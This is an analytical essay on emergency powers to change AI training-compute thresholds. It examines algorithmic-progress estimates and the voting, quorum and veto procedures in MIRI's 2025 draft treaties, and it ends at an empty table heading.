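# Emergency powers for bodies that oversee AI training compute

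## Compute thresholds and why they may need changing at short notice

Some laws and several draft treaties regulate artificial intelligence models by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer who exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold, must report the work, accept supervision or stop. Changing the threshold normally takes a vote or a consultation. An emergency power would let an official or a small body change it first and seek agreement afterwards, or order a halt to a particular project. As far as public records show, no body that oversees AI training compute has yet used such a power, so the evidence consists of legal text, the arguments of the people who drafted it, and experience in other fields.

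An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A training run is a computation that sets or adjusts them. Chips process data, compare the model's output with a target and adjust the parameters slightly, repeating this many times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps in the run, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For the usual kind of language model, it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. Training compute is different from the speed of a chip or cluster, which is measured in FLOP per second.

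Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives the two usual reasons. More training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Compute also comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders can detect it, count it and deny people access to it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that a compute limit applies before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

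### Four figures on one scale

Four thresholds recur in the laws and drafts. The two lowest come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a long halt to frontier AI development. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

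| Training compute | Where the figure appears | What happens above it | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | The same draft | Ban | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, in force | Presumption of "systemic risk", with extra duties | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked | Reporting to the government | 200 years |

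The times are based on each chip performing about 10^15 operations a second and never idling. Real runs are slower. Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at half of peak speed when they estimate the cost of training runs.

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so their proposed ban would cover new models trained with as much compute as models that anyone can already download. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulating at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousand-fold difference.

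### The main objection, and the reply

A model's abilities no longer depend on its training compute alone. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes three ways developers can now gain capability after training. They can let a model reason for longer or sample many answers at inference (when people use the trained model), add software that gives it tools and memory, or compress a large model's abilities into one that runs on consumer hardware. By his account, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more compute at inference. None of the EU, US and British threshold regimes he surveyed attaches any duty to inference. Sara Hooker, a researcher he cites, goes further and argues that the link between training compute and risk was never stable enough to regulate on.

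Defenders of thresholds usually concede most of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper Scholefield and colleagues summarise, treat the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models worth examining. What happens to those models then depends on the examination. Ansari himself comes close to this view, calling thresholds necessary but insufficient. Barnett (2026) partly answers the concern about inference in *The Closing Window*, noting that if dangerous inference needs a great deal of compute, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

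The reply works better for thresholds that open an inquiry than for those that ban training outright. A threshold that opens an inquiry can be crude, but a ban has no second stage to correct it, so a misplaced figure either forbids harmless work or allows a dangerous model. The objection also limits what moving the figure can achieve. If a new danger comes from the way people run an existing model, a lower training limit does nothing about it. A regulator would instead need a stop order, which is an instruction to pause, alter or end a particular training run, or to withdraw a model.

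### Slow drift and sudden jumps

Even a good filter goes out of date. Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year, so a fixed limit permits steadily more capable models. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g every year. To hold the permitted capability constant, the threshold has to fall at the same rate:

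T(t) = T0 / g^t

where T0 is the threshold today and t is the time in years.

The most widely used value of g comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They fitted a scaling law with a time trend to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to g = 3. The draft by Scher and colleagues attaches a period of thirty days to emergency changes. Over that period, the threshold must be divided by 3^(30/365), a fall of about 9%. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would become 9.1 × 10^23, which is too small a change to need an emergency power.

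But progress also comes in jumps. The same study estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute when it appeared in 2017. If someone published an equally large improvement tomorrow, the limit would have to drop at once from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP to keep capability constant. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would be monitoring, would need two years to reach the old limit and about 101 days to reach the new one. Scher and colleagues worry about jumps because they may give very little warning that a limit is failing, whereas steady drift gives plenty.

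The 7.2 estimate has a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, so the new limit could be between 3 × 10^23 and 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the sixteen chips could take between 222 and 16 days to reach it.

### What newer estimates do to the sum

Work since 2024 has produced both higher and lower estimates of g. The lower ones come from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the savings to larger scales. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year, whereas the 2024 study implies a 22,000-fold gain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public data from 2019 to 2025 and measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, mostly from better data. Their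 largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, and they warn that many gains appear only at larger scales.

Studies of finished models give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on one capability scale and estimated about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. In February 2026 Anson Ho, first author on both the 2024 and 2025 studies, gave a best guess of 10 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, counting training after the main run, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that his guess might change from day to day. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, based on how quickly later models match a given score with less compute. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B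 and Grok 3, whose developers had used compute so inefficiently that almost any successor looked efficient.

| Estimate | g per year | Fall in 30 days | A 10^24 limit after one year | Time for drift to equal a 7.2-fold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 4% | 6.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 6% | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 9% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.8 years |
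| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 14% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 17% | 1.0 × 10^23 | 10 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 29% | 1.7 × 10^22 | 6 months |

These figures measure different things. The experiments isolate particular improvements in the main training run, while the surveys compare finished models, whatever mix of algorithms and data went into them. The surveys also differ in which models they count. Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 study, left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model. A regulator wants to know what somebody could build under the limit by any means, which is an argument for planning on the higher figures. However, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the older 8.4-month halving time in its baseline.

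The choice of estimate matters less for emergency powers than for the regular review timetable. Even at 60-fold a year, thirty days of drift takes 29% off the limit, compared with 86% for a transformer-sized jump. But at 10-fold a year, a threshold that a conference revisits annually is ten times too generous by the next meeting. One treaty proposal in the review by Scholefield and colleagues has a yearly meeting of this kind, while Heim and Koessler would revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. If the regular procedure cannot keep up with drift, officials will be tempted to use the emergency procedure for routine work.

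The transformer was not the only sudden jump in efficiency. Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and work through a problem before answering, reduced the compute needed for some science and mathematics benchmarks roughly tenfold, by an estimate that Epoch AI reports. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers, and describe progress as long stretches of refinement with rare changes of design in between. They also found that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Someone with sixteen chips may therefore gain much less from a new design than the worked sum suggests. But the design may also look unremarkable in small trials, in which case its importance becomes clear only once a large developer has scaled it up.

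Regulators who lower a compute threshold must still find the developers who break it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that detecting hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. An emergency change can bind developers already under supervision from the day it takes effect, but it may achieve little against a concealed cluster.

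### Questions to ask of an emergency power

Legal texts that grant such powers differ mainly in how they answer eight questions.

- What is the trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may act? It might be a measured event, such as a model reaching a certain score, or an official's judgement that waiting would be dangerous.
- Who decides: one official, a committee, a government, a court?
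- What is the scope? An emergency change alters the rule for everybody, while a stop order reaches one run or one model.
- In which direction may the power move the rule? A text may allow only tightening, or loosening as well.
- Is there an expiry date, on which the measure ends unless somebody confirms or renews it?
- Who holds the confirmation vote that decides whether it continues, and by what majority?
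- What is the default outcome if the voters reach no decision? After a deadlock, a measure that lapses without approval and a measure that stands unless voters reject it lead to opposite results.
- Can the developer obtain a review, or compensation if the order turns out to have been a mistake?

The direction of a change matters because wrongly loosening a threshold is harder to undo than wrongly tightening it. A regulator that wrongly tightens a threshold can reverse the change, although the developer will have lost time and money. But somebody may train a dangerous model while a threshold is too loose, and Barnett points out that governments may have no way to verify that every copy of a trained model is gone.

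Any answer to these questions trades off two errors. In a false alarm, the body uses its power when the danger is not real or could have waited for the normal procedure. In a missed emergency, the danger is real but the body does not act, acts too late, or lets a justified measure lapse. An easy trigger and a single decision-maker make missed emergencies rarer and false alarms more common, while requiring a vote that is hard to pass has the opposite effect. Writers who fear extinction, such as those at MIRI, will accept many false alarms to avoid one missed emergency, which is reasonable given their premises. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely will give more weight to the chips left idle and to the risk that governing by emergency powers becomes a habit.

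The one piece of quantitative evidence on how often each error would happen is discouraging. In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress, and their statistical method took two to three months to detect it under moderate noise. When they simulated steady progress, the method still falsely indicated an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases to examine more closely, and a better one may well exist. But an oversight body that waited for this kind of signal after a transformer-sized discovery would use up most of the 101 days that sixteen unmonitored chips need to reach the new limit.

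## The 2025 superintelligence treaty draft and its fifteen-member council

Early proposals for a compute cap gave no one the power to change it quickly. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty under which states would ban development above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate it above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP. He expected both thresholds to fall as algorithms improved. His draft leaves revisions to a conference in Geneva that would meet at least once a year, but it contains no rule for how the delegates would decide.

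The 2023 draft relies on national governments to handle emergencies. Each state must develop a plan for halting dangerous AI development quickly and test it regularly. The draft's examples are stopping a training run just before or after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, and cutting off access to a model that people use over the internet. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a policy paper addressed to the British AI Safety Summit of 2023, describes drills in which regulators would time how long they take to do either. Neither measure changes the limit itself. A state may also adopt stricter rules at any time, so a government could quickly tighten the limit, but only for its own developers. The draft commits states to negotiate over an international agency that would adjust both thresholds, but gives no procedure for doing so.

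Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would oversee it. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms but could raise it only if that were safe, and he suggests provable guarantees as the standard. He specifies no deadline, vote or appeal. His scheme might still put a lower cap into practice quickly, because clusters of roughly a thousand H100 chips or more would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep computing, and the controller could withhold it. He wants courts to handle stop orders, under legislation that sets out when a judge may halt training that endangers the public.

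### The agency and its Director-General

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* supplies much of the missing procedure. It was published in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Like the later draft by Scher and colleagues, the treaty draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also requires developers to report runs above 10^22 FLOP. It separately bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to train existing models further, because many models above the main limit are already public and nobody can recall them.

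The drafters say that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they call their figures guesses. When a commenter on the LessWrong post *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* pointed to MIRI's draft as an existing answer, the post's author replied that such drafts would go nowhere and so would not determine what a real treaty contained. That forecast may be right, but the draft is still useful as a worked example because any treaty with an adjustable threshold will have to answer the same procedural questions.

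Under MIRI's *Article III*, a new International Superintelligence Agency would have three organs. All member states sit in the Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year, sets policy and the budget, and elects members of the council. The Executive Council has fifteen seats. Five belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and ten go to states elected for two-year terms with geographical balance in mind. The Technical Secretariat handles monitoring and technical work. It is led by a Director-General, whom the council can appoint or recall by a two-thirds majority and who serves a four-year term, renewable once. MIRI took the names of the organs from the body that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention and modelled the council's procedures on those of the IAEA's Board of Governors.

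### From one official's decision to a council vote

Normally the Director-General proposes a change to a technical definition, and the change takes effect if a majority of the council approves it. Under the emergency power, the change takes effect before the council votes on it.

1. The Director-General concludes that a change is time-sensitive and that inaction poses a security risk.
2. The Director-General immediately alters a FLOP threshold, the size of chip cluster that owners must keep in a monitored facility, or the boundary of the research that the treaty restricts.
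3. The change stays in effect for thirty days.
4. The council looks for consensus, with the Director-General's help. If it has found none after 24 hours, it votes.
5. A majority of the members present and voting keeps the change in force. Any other result rejects it.

The Director-General can therefore put a change into effect alone for a month, but has no easier way to make it last. Once confirmed, a change does not expire, and the council can revisit it only if someone starts the ordinary procedure.

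MIRI defends the arrangement on grounds of speed. In its notes, it concedes that world leaders may hesitate to delegate so much to technical experts, but responds that the experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions or keep up with the field. It also raises the alternative of giving each definition its own procedure, depending on how much a change would affect people and how fast the technology moves.

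That alternative has much to recommend it, because the three things the Director-General can change work very differently. A new FLOP threshold can bind supervised developers the same day, but a new cluster size requires people to move hardware. If the Director-General lowered the training limit to match a discovery as large as the transformer, sixteen unmonitored H100s could still reach the new limit in 101 days. To restore the old margin of two years, the Director-General would also have to cut the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster from sixteen chips to about two, which cost roughly $70,000 at 2025 prices. Far more people own two chips than sixteen, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version of the treaty describes as about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

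Those owners would have to move their chips to monitored facilities. The draft gives states 120 days to do this when the treaty takes effect, but sets no period for later changes. It also requires fourteen days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, except for emergency transfers. A thirty-day change in cluster size could easily expire before most of the hardware had moved.

If national law followed the agency's definitions automatically, one official could make a scientist's current project unlawful within a day by changing the boundary of restricted research, because each state must penalise people who do banned research. Thirty days may be long enough to stop a dangerous paper from appearing. But if the council then rejects the change, the author can publish the method, and a later vote can't undo that.

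A lower training threshold also affects when states may use force. The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of the limits, without the agency's authorisation, is trying to build superintelligence. If there is credible evidence of such an attempt, other states may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary and proportionate, and the council reviews them afterwards. States should normally try measures such as sanctions first, but the draft waives this requirement in emergencies and time-sensitive situations, the same circumstances in which the Director-General would change a threshold. The Director-General could thus, without a second signature, widen for a month the set of training runs that might expose a country to attack.

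### Counting the votes

A vote is valid only if a quorum of two thirds of the council, or ten of its fifteen members, is present. Each member has one vote. If nobody present abstains, the numbers are as follows.

| Members voting | Votes that confirm the change | Votes that defeat it | Confirming votes as a share of all 15 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| 12 | 7 | 6 | 47% |
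| 13 | 7 | 7 | 47% |
| 14 | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 53% |

When only ten of the council's fifteen members attend, six states can make an emergency change permanent for every member of the treaty. A tie defeats the change, so five votes are enough to block it.

The number of votes needed could fall below six. In United Nations practice, members who abstain do not count as "voting", and the draft does not define the phrase. If it has its usual meaning, ten members could attend, five could abstain, and a vote of three to two would decide the matter. MIRI's notes describe a stricter test, approval by a simple majority of "Executive Council members", which would always take eight votes. The two tests give different results when a change wins six or seven votes at a thinly attended meeting. The article is the operative text, so the lower figure would presumably prevail, but a state on the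 losing side would have a fair argument for the stricter test.

The five permanent members have guaranteed seats but no veto. The ten elected members form a quorum by themselves, so they could confirm a change without any permanent member present. The United States and China could both oppose a lower threshold and lose by thirteen votes to two, even though they lead the world in AI and the new limit would mostly bind their own companies. This stops one powerful state from obstructing the treaty, which is valuable if the danger is as great as MIRI believes. But the council has no police force, so it would depend on the United States and China to enforce a rule they had both voted against. The version that MIRI summarised in 2026 keeps the thirty-day power but gives the decision to those two countries, each with a veto.

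### Winning by staying away

The quorum creates a serious weakness because it lets six of the fifteen members end an emergency change by staying away. The remaining nine are too few to hold a vote, and the change lapses after thirty days without the council's approval.

Opponents of a change can sometimes block it by boycotting a meeting where they would lose the vote. Suppose nine of the fifteen members support a lower threshold and six oppose it. If everyone attends, the change passes by nine votes to six. If the six opponents stay away, the meeting falls short of the ten members needed for a quorum, and the change fails. Seven opponents could block it the same way, and eight could vote it down. Five could do neither, because the other ten members would still make a quorum. Against determined opposition, a change therefore needs ten supporters to attend, which is two-thirds of the whole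 council, even though the draft prescribes a simple majority.

The five permanent members and any one elected member could organise such a boycott, as could six elected members. The absent members need not all be opponents, since four opponents and two governments still reviewing the evidence would have the same effect if they stayed away.

MIRI's notes trace the council's decision-making rules to the IAEA, and the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* does contain them. Two thirds of the Board of Governors make a quorum, and most decisions need a majority of those present and voting. When the IAEA's board cannot meet, the existing rules generally stay in place and the members can try again the following week, so a boycott only delays a decision. But when a measure expires after thirty days, the same quorum allows enough members to end it by boycotting meetings until then.

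Keeping the emergency change in force until the council has voted would shift the advantage to its supporters, since six of them could keep an unpopular change in force by staying away. Better options seem to be remote voting, or a second meeting with no quorum requirement after a failed first one, so that absent members would lose their vote without blocking the decision. Negotiators would have to settle this before the treaty took effect, because a later change to the voting procedures counts as an amendment, which a single state can block.

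### Stop orders, exemptions and amendments

Article IV of MIRI's draft gives the agency a second quick power, with fewer conditions than the first. If monitoring reveals worrisome capabilities or behaviour, the agency can pause a training run "or class of training runs" until it considers them safe to continue. The pause needs no council vote and has no expiry date.

The word "class" could allow a Director-General to avoid the limits on the emergency power. One who expected to lose the council vote on a lower threshold could instead try to pause every monitored run above the desired figure. This would affect monitored developers in much the same way, but without starting the thirty-day clock. The agency would need worrying results from monitoring before it could order a pause, and it monitors only the runs that developers must report, so a pause would not reach anyone training below 10^22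 FLOP. A majority of the council might also intervene under its general duty to oversee the secretariat. But the draft does not require the agency to bring a pause to the council, however long it lasts.

The two powers also interact in a way that MIRI may not have intended. A state that discovers a training run above the limit must halt it, and the run may resume only with the agency's approval. If a developer has already used 5 × 10^23 FLOP on an approved run when the Director-General lowers the limit to 1.4 × 10^23, the run has to stop, because the draft has no transitional rule for work in progress. If the council rejects the new limit a month later, the run becomes lawful again, but on a literal reading the developer still needs the agency's permission to restart.

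Exemptions are harder to obtain than restrictions. The council can allow training above the limit for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety research, but only by a two-thirds vote and only if the Director-General considers the activity safe. A two-thirds vote means ten votes if it is counted against the full council, or seven at a meeting of ten if it is counted against those voting. The stricter rule fits the treaty's aim, since a mistaken exemption might produce a dangerous model, whereas a mistaken refusal would block a useful one. Yet an ordinary majority can raise the general threshold if the Director-General proposes it, so exempting one medical model could take more votes than raising the limit for every model.

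Amendments to the treaty itself face the strictest requirements, and any one member state can block them. MIRI's *Article XIV* requires a third of the member states to support considering a proposal, and then all of them to accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the proposal, a non-objection rule applies, and the amendment passes unless at least one state rejects it within ninety days.

MIRI explains the strictness as protection against short-term pressure to relax thresholds or weaken the treaty. But the strictness doesn't protect thresholds, because the draft classes them as technical matters that the council can change by majority. The Director-General's control over proposals protects them from a lax council instead. That makes the choice of Director-General unusually important, and the permanent members have no special say in it.

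### Gaps in the emergency clause

Article III does not specify when the 24 hours begin. They might run from the emergency change, from the council's first meeting on it, or from the end of the thirty days. If they begin with the change, members vote on the second day, with little evidence beyond what the Director-General has shown them. If they begin when the thirty days run out, the council cannot approve the change until a day after the deadline, unless it reaches consensus at once. The council would do best to begin well before the deadline, but the article does not require its chair to call a meeting, so a chair who opposed the change could let the thirty days pass without one.

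The draft also leaves unclear whether the council can end a change early. It provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days", which suggests that even if the council unanimously rejected a change on the third day, the new limit would stay in force for almost four more weeks. But it also provides that the council "shall reject" a change without majority support, which suggests that the council can end a change early.

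Nothing prevents the Director-General from reissuing a change that has lapsed. This could be sensible after a boycott, since it would give the council another month to assemble a quorum. But if the council had clearly voted the change down, reissuing it would let one official govern by successive thirty-day orders. Eight members could vote down every order and still lack the ten votes required for a recall when all fifteen take part. A rule allowing one reissue, and only if no vote had taken place, would give the council more time after a boycott without letting the Director-General override a defeat.

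The clause allows thresholds to be loosened as well as tightened. Its trigger, that inaction poses a security risk, suggests that it was meant for tightening. But a government under cyberattack might argue that it urgently needed to train a larger model for its defence, and that refusing would pose the greater risk. If the Director-General raised the ban from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, a facility with 10,000 H100s running at half of their peak speed could train a model at the new limit in about 23 days. The council could then restore the old limit on schedule, but the model would already exist. Adding one word, so that emergency changes could only make thresholds *stricter*, would prevent this with little effect on the treaty's purpose.

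Finally, the draft does not define "security risk" and gives no one a way to contest a finding of one. Its disputes procedure deals with complaints by one state about another, and gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. States may appeal to the Director-General or the council if the agency takes too long to approve a training run, but they have no right to appeal against a pause or a lowered limit. Developers have no right of appeal under the treaty, and any compensation for a mistaken order would depend on national law. In its notes, MIRI recognises the danger that "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions, and offers careful review as the answer. But the only review of an emergency change is the council's vote, and no one has to show members the evidence before they vote.

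## The November 2025 US–China draft and its veto

MIRI gave up the fifteen-member council within two months. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a new draft agreement in the report by Scher and colleagues. The draft keeps the thresholds and the Director-General's thirty-day power, but the Executive Council that decides what happens after the thirty days initially has only two members, the United States and China. The Director-General leads a staff called the Coalition Technical Body. The draft drops the yearly conference of all member states. Other countries that join must follow decisions on which they have no vote, although the Council may invite some of them to its debates.

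Both members must agree to any decision of the Council itself, such as adopting the budget. Either member may veto a decision of the technical body. Because the Council has only two members, these rules differ only when a government does not respond, which blocks a Council decision but lets a decision of the technical body stand.

Scher and colleagues want the Council to reflect the current balance of power. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also argue that an agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to consent to a change. That is a fair point if the Council decides by consensus, since every new member would bring another veto, but the September draft let a majority override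 an objector. A Council of two can confirm a change quickly when both governments agree, but it has no way to break a tie.

### From day 0 to day 30

If researchers make a discovery as large as the transformer and the Director-General lowers the threshold for banned training from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the new limit applies immediately in every member state. The trigger is the same as in September, and the draft still does not define a security risk.

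Over the next month, the two governments examine the evidence. This is an improvement on the draft's predecessor, which didn't require anyone to show the council anything. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, and each government also runs its own checks through its intelligence services.

When the thirty days end, the new limit continues with no expiry date if both governments approve it. If either refuses, the old limit returns. There is no quorum requirement, and a government that wants to end a change gains nothing by staying away from a meeting, because it can refuse approval.

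The month of delay achieves little on its own, because once the old limit is restored, a facility with 10,000 H100s running at half their peak speed could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in 2.3 days.

Oddly, an emergency change lapses unless both governments approve it, while an ordinary one survives if neither reacts, because the ordinary procedure lets the technical body alter a threshold "subject to the Executive Council's veto power". The difference would matter if one government were changing leadership, or if it could tolerate a lower limit but did not want to endorse it in public. A careful Director-General might therefore start both procedures on the same day. Even this might not work, because another clause has the technical body only *proposing* such changes, which suggests that ordinary changes need approval too.

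### Early vetoes, repeated orders and loosening

As in September, the text leaves unclear whether a change can end before its thirty days are up. The wording seems to guarantee a full month, but it now has to be read alongside the general veto, which has no exception for emergencies. MIRI's explanations lean towards allowing an earlier veto. Its 2026 summary describes emergency updates that last "up to thirty days", and a post about countries outside the agreement describes them as effective for thirty days "unless the Council objects". The second phrase could also mean that only the two governments together can end a change early.

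If either government can veto a change immediately, the emergency power lasts only until one of them objects, which might take a few hours. If neither can, the Director-General can keep a limit in place for a month even if both object. A lawyer would probably favour the guaranteed month, since a specific clause normally overrides a general one, but a government that disliked an order would argue that it could veto it immediately.

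The draft, like its predecessor, does not forbid the Director-General to reissue a change that has lapsed. How much this matters also depends on whether the veto is immediate. An immediate veto would let the objecting government strike down each new order as it appeared. Without one, the Director-General could issue the same limit every month, and the objecting government could not dismiss the Director-General on its own, because a recall needs both governments. A Director-General with the support of one government could then keep a temporary limit in place indefinitely over the other's objection.

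The draft also does not prevent emergency changes from loosening restrictions. This is less worrying for the training limit than it was in September. Inspectors from both governments must now approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, so raising the limit would not by itself let anyone train a larger model.

The Director-General's other two settings have no such protection. If the Director-General raised the limit on unmonitored clusters from 16 to 1,000 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, before the Council had to decide anything. If the Director-General moved a line of research out of the restricted category, the Council could restore the restriction a month later, but the results might already be public.

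### What the consensus rule protects

Scher and colleagues describe their agreement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax thresholds, because both governments must consent to relaxing them. This is true of permanent loosening. If the United States wanted to raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, China could refuse and the limit would stay at 10^24. But both governments must also consent to keeping an emergency tightening beyond thirty days, so either one can restore the looser limit by refusing.

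The protection also weakens over time. A government that wants a laxer regime can get one without proposing it, by refusing to lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a limit left unchanged for two years becomes nine times too high. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the limit becomes a hundred times too high. The draft tries to slow these gains by restricting research into more efficient training, but any gains that still occur would loosen the regime if the thresholds stayed the same.

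MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls it a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using methods from before the agreement, and another gamble that 10^22 FLOP will remain too little after some illicit research. The emergency power exists for when either assumption looks wrong. The agreement then depends on both governments interpreting the evidence in the same way.

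The US and Chinese governments may well differ in how much they worry about superintelligence. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union. It describes a plausible starting point in which one government is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other is only worried enough to hesitate. Under the November draft, the less worried government would decide whether an emergency limit survived.

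This default is strange for writers who would accept many false alarms to avoid one missed emergency. They could easily have written the reverse rule, under which an emergency tightening continues until both governments agree to lift it. One official and one government could then impose a lasting limit on the other government, and it is hard to imagine either government signing such a text. That may be reason enough for the veto, but the notes to the draft defend the veto without discussing the alternative.

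Consensus offers no protection if the United States and China both want to weaken the agreement. They can amend any article between themselves, and the amendment binds every other member without a vote. In the September draft, any state could block an amendment. Under the November draft, no third country could stop Washington and Beijing if they decided they would rather race, or traded a higher limit for a concession on an unrelated matter.

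### Approval before a run

For individual training runs, the draft has the opposite default, and a run above 10^22 FLOP cannot start unless both governments agree. A state must report any such run it plans and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing. Either country's inspectors may refuse or require changes, and the draft does not limit their grounds.

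This lets a government that has lost an emergency limit keep it in practice by telling its inspectors to refuse every new run above the figure it wanted. The old limit formally returns, but no declared facility in any member state can start a run above that figure without that government's consent. The other government could retaliate by refusing every run, which would stop all supervised training. MIRI might not object much to that, but it would delay useful models, such as a new diagnostic model for a hospital.

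The November draft also adds an AI Technique Whitelist. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only the methods on it. The technical body can add new methods, subject to the veto. If somebody invented a successor to the transformer, supervised developers could not use it to make their runs more capable until the technical body had listed it.

The emergency power therefore matters most for runs below 10^22 FLOP, where there are no inspectors and no list, and least for large supervised runs. After a discovery as large as the transformer, the Director-General would want to lower the monitoring threshold to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can reach that figure in about a day, while the present threshold takes them a week. If one government let the change lapse, runs between the two figures would again go unsupervised, and the other government would have no inspectors on site to refuse them.

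### Pauses and power cuts

Once a run has started, a government that wants it to continue has the advantage. The technical body can still pause a run or a whole class of runs, and in the September draft no single state could undo such a pause. In the November draft, a pause seems to fall under the general veto. The inspectors approve a run before it starts but have no stated right to withdraw that approval. On a plain reading, a government could veto a pause on its own company's run even if everyone else wanted it.

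Inspectors could probably work around this. The draft lets them require modifications, so they could approve a run only up to a checkpoint and demand a new application for the rest. Each stage would then need both signatures, and a disagreement halfway through would end the run instead of letting it finish. The draft would be safer if it required staged approval for every run close to the limit.

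A different rule covers chips whose use nobody can check. If the technical body concludes that it cannot adequately verify that chips are not doing forbidden training, the owners must switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. The body does not have to find that anything dangerous has happened. This is the most cautious power in the draft, and it could affect a great deal of hardware in the early years. In a post about covert projects, MIRI describes switching chips off as technically simple but costly, and says that chips that could securely report what kind of work they were doing are still years away.

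A government might try to veto the conclusion that its chips are unverifiable. The better argument is that the chips must stay off anyway, because a veto would not make them verifiable, but the draft does not settle the point. The draft also allows for equipment that would let the Council disable chips remotely, but the Council could use it only if both governments agreed, so it would not help against either of them.

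The table shows what happens when one government says yes and the other says no, assuming the veto covers every decision the technical body makes.

| Decision | Result of one refusal | Government that gets its way |
|---|---|---|
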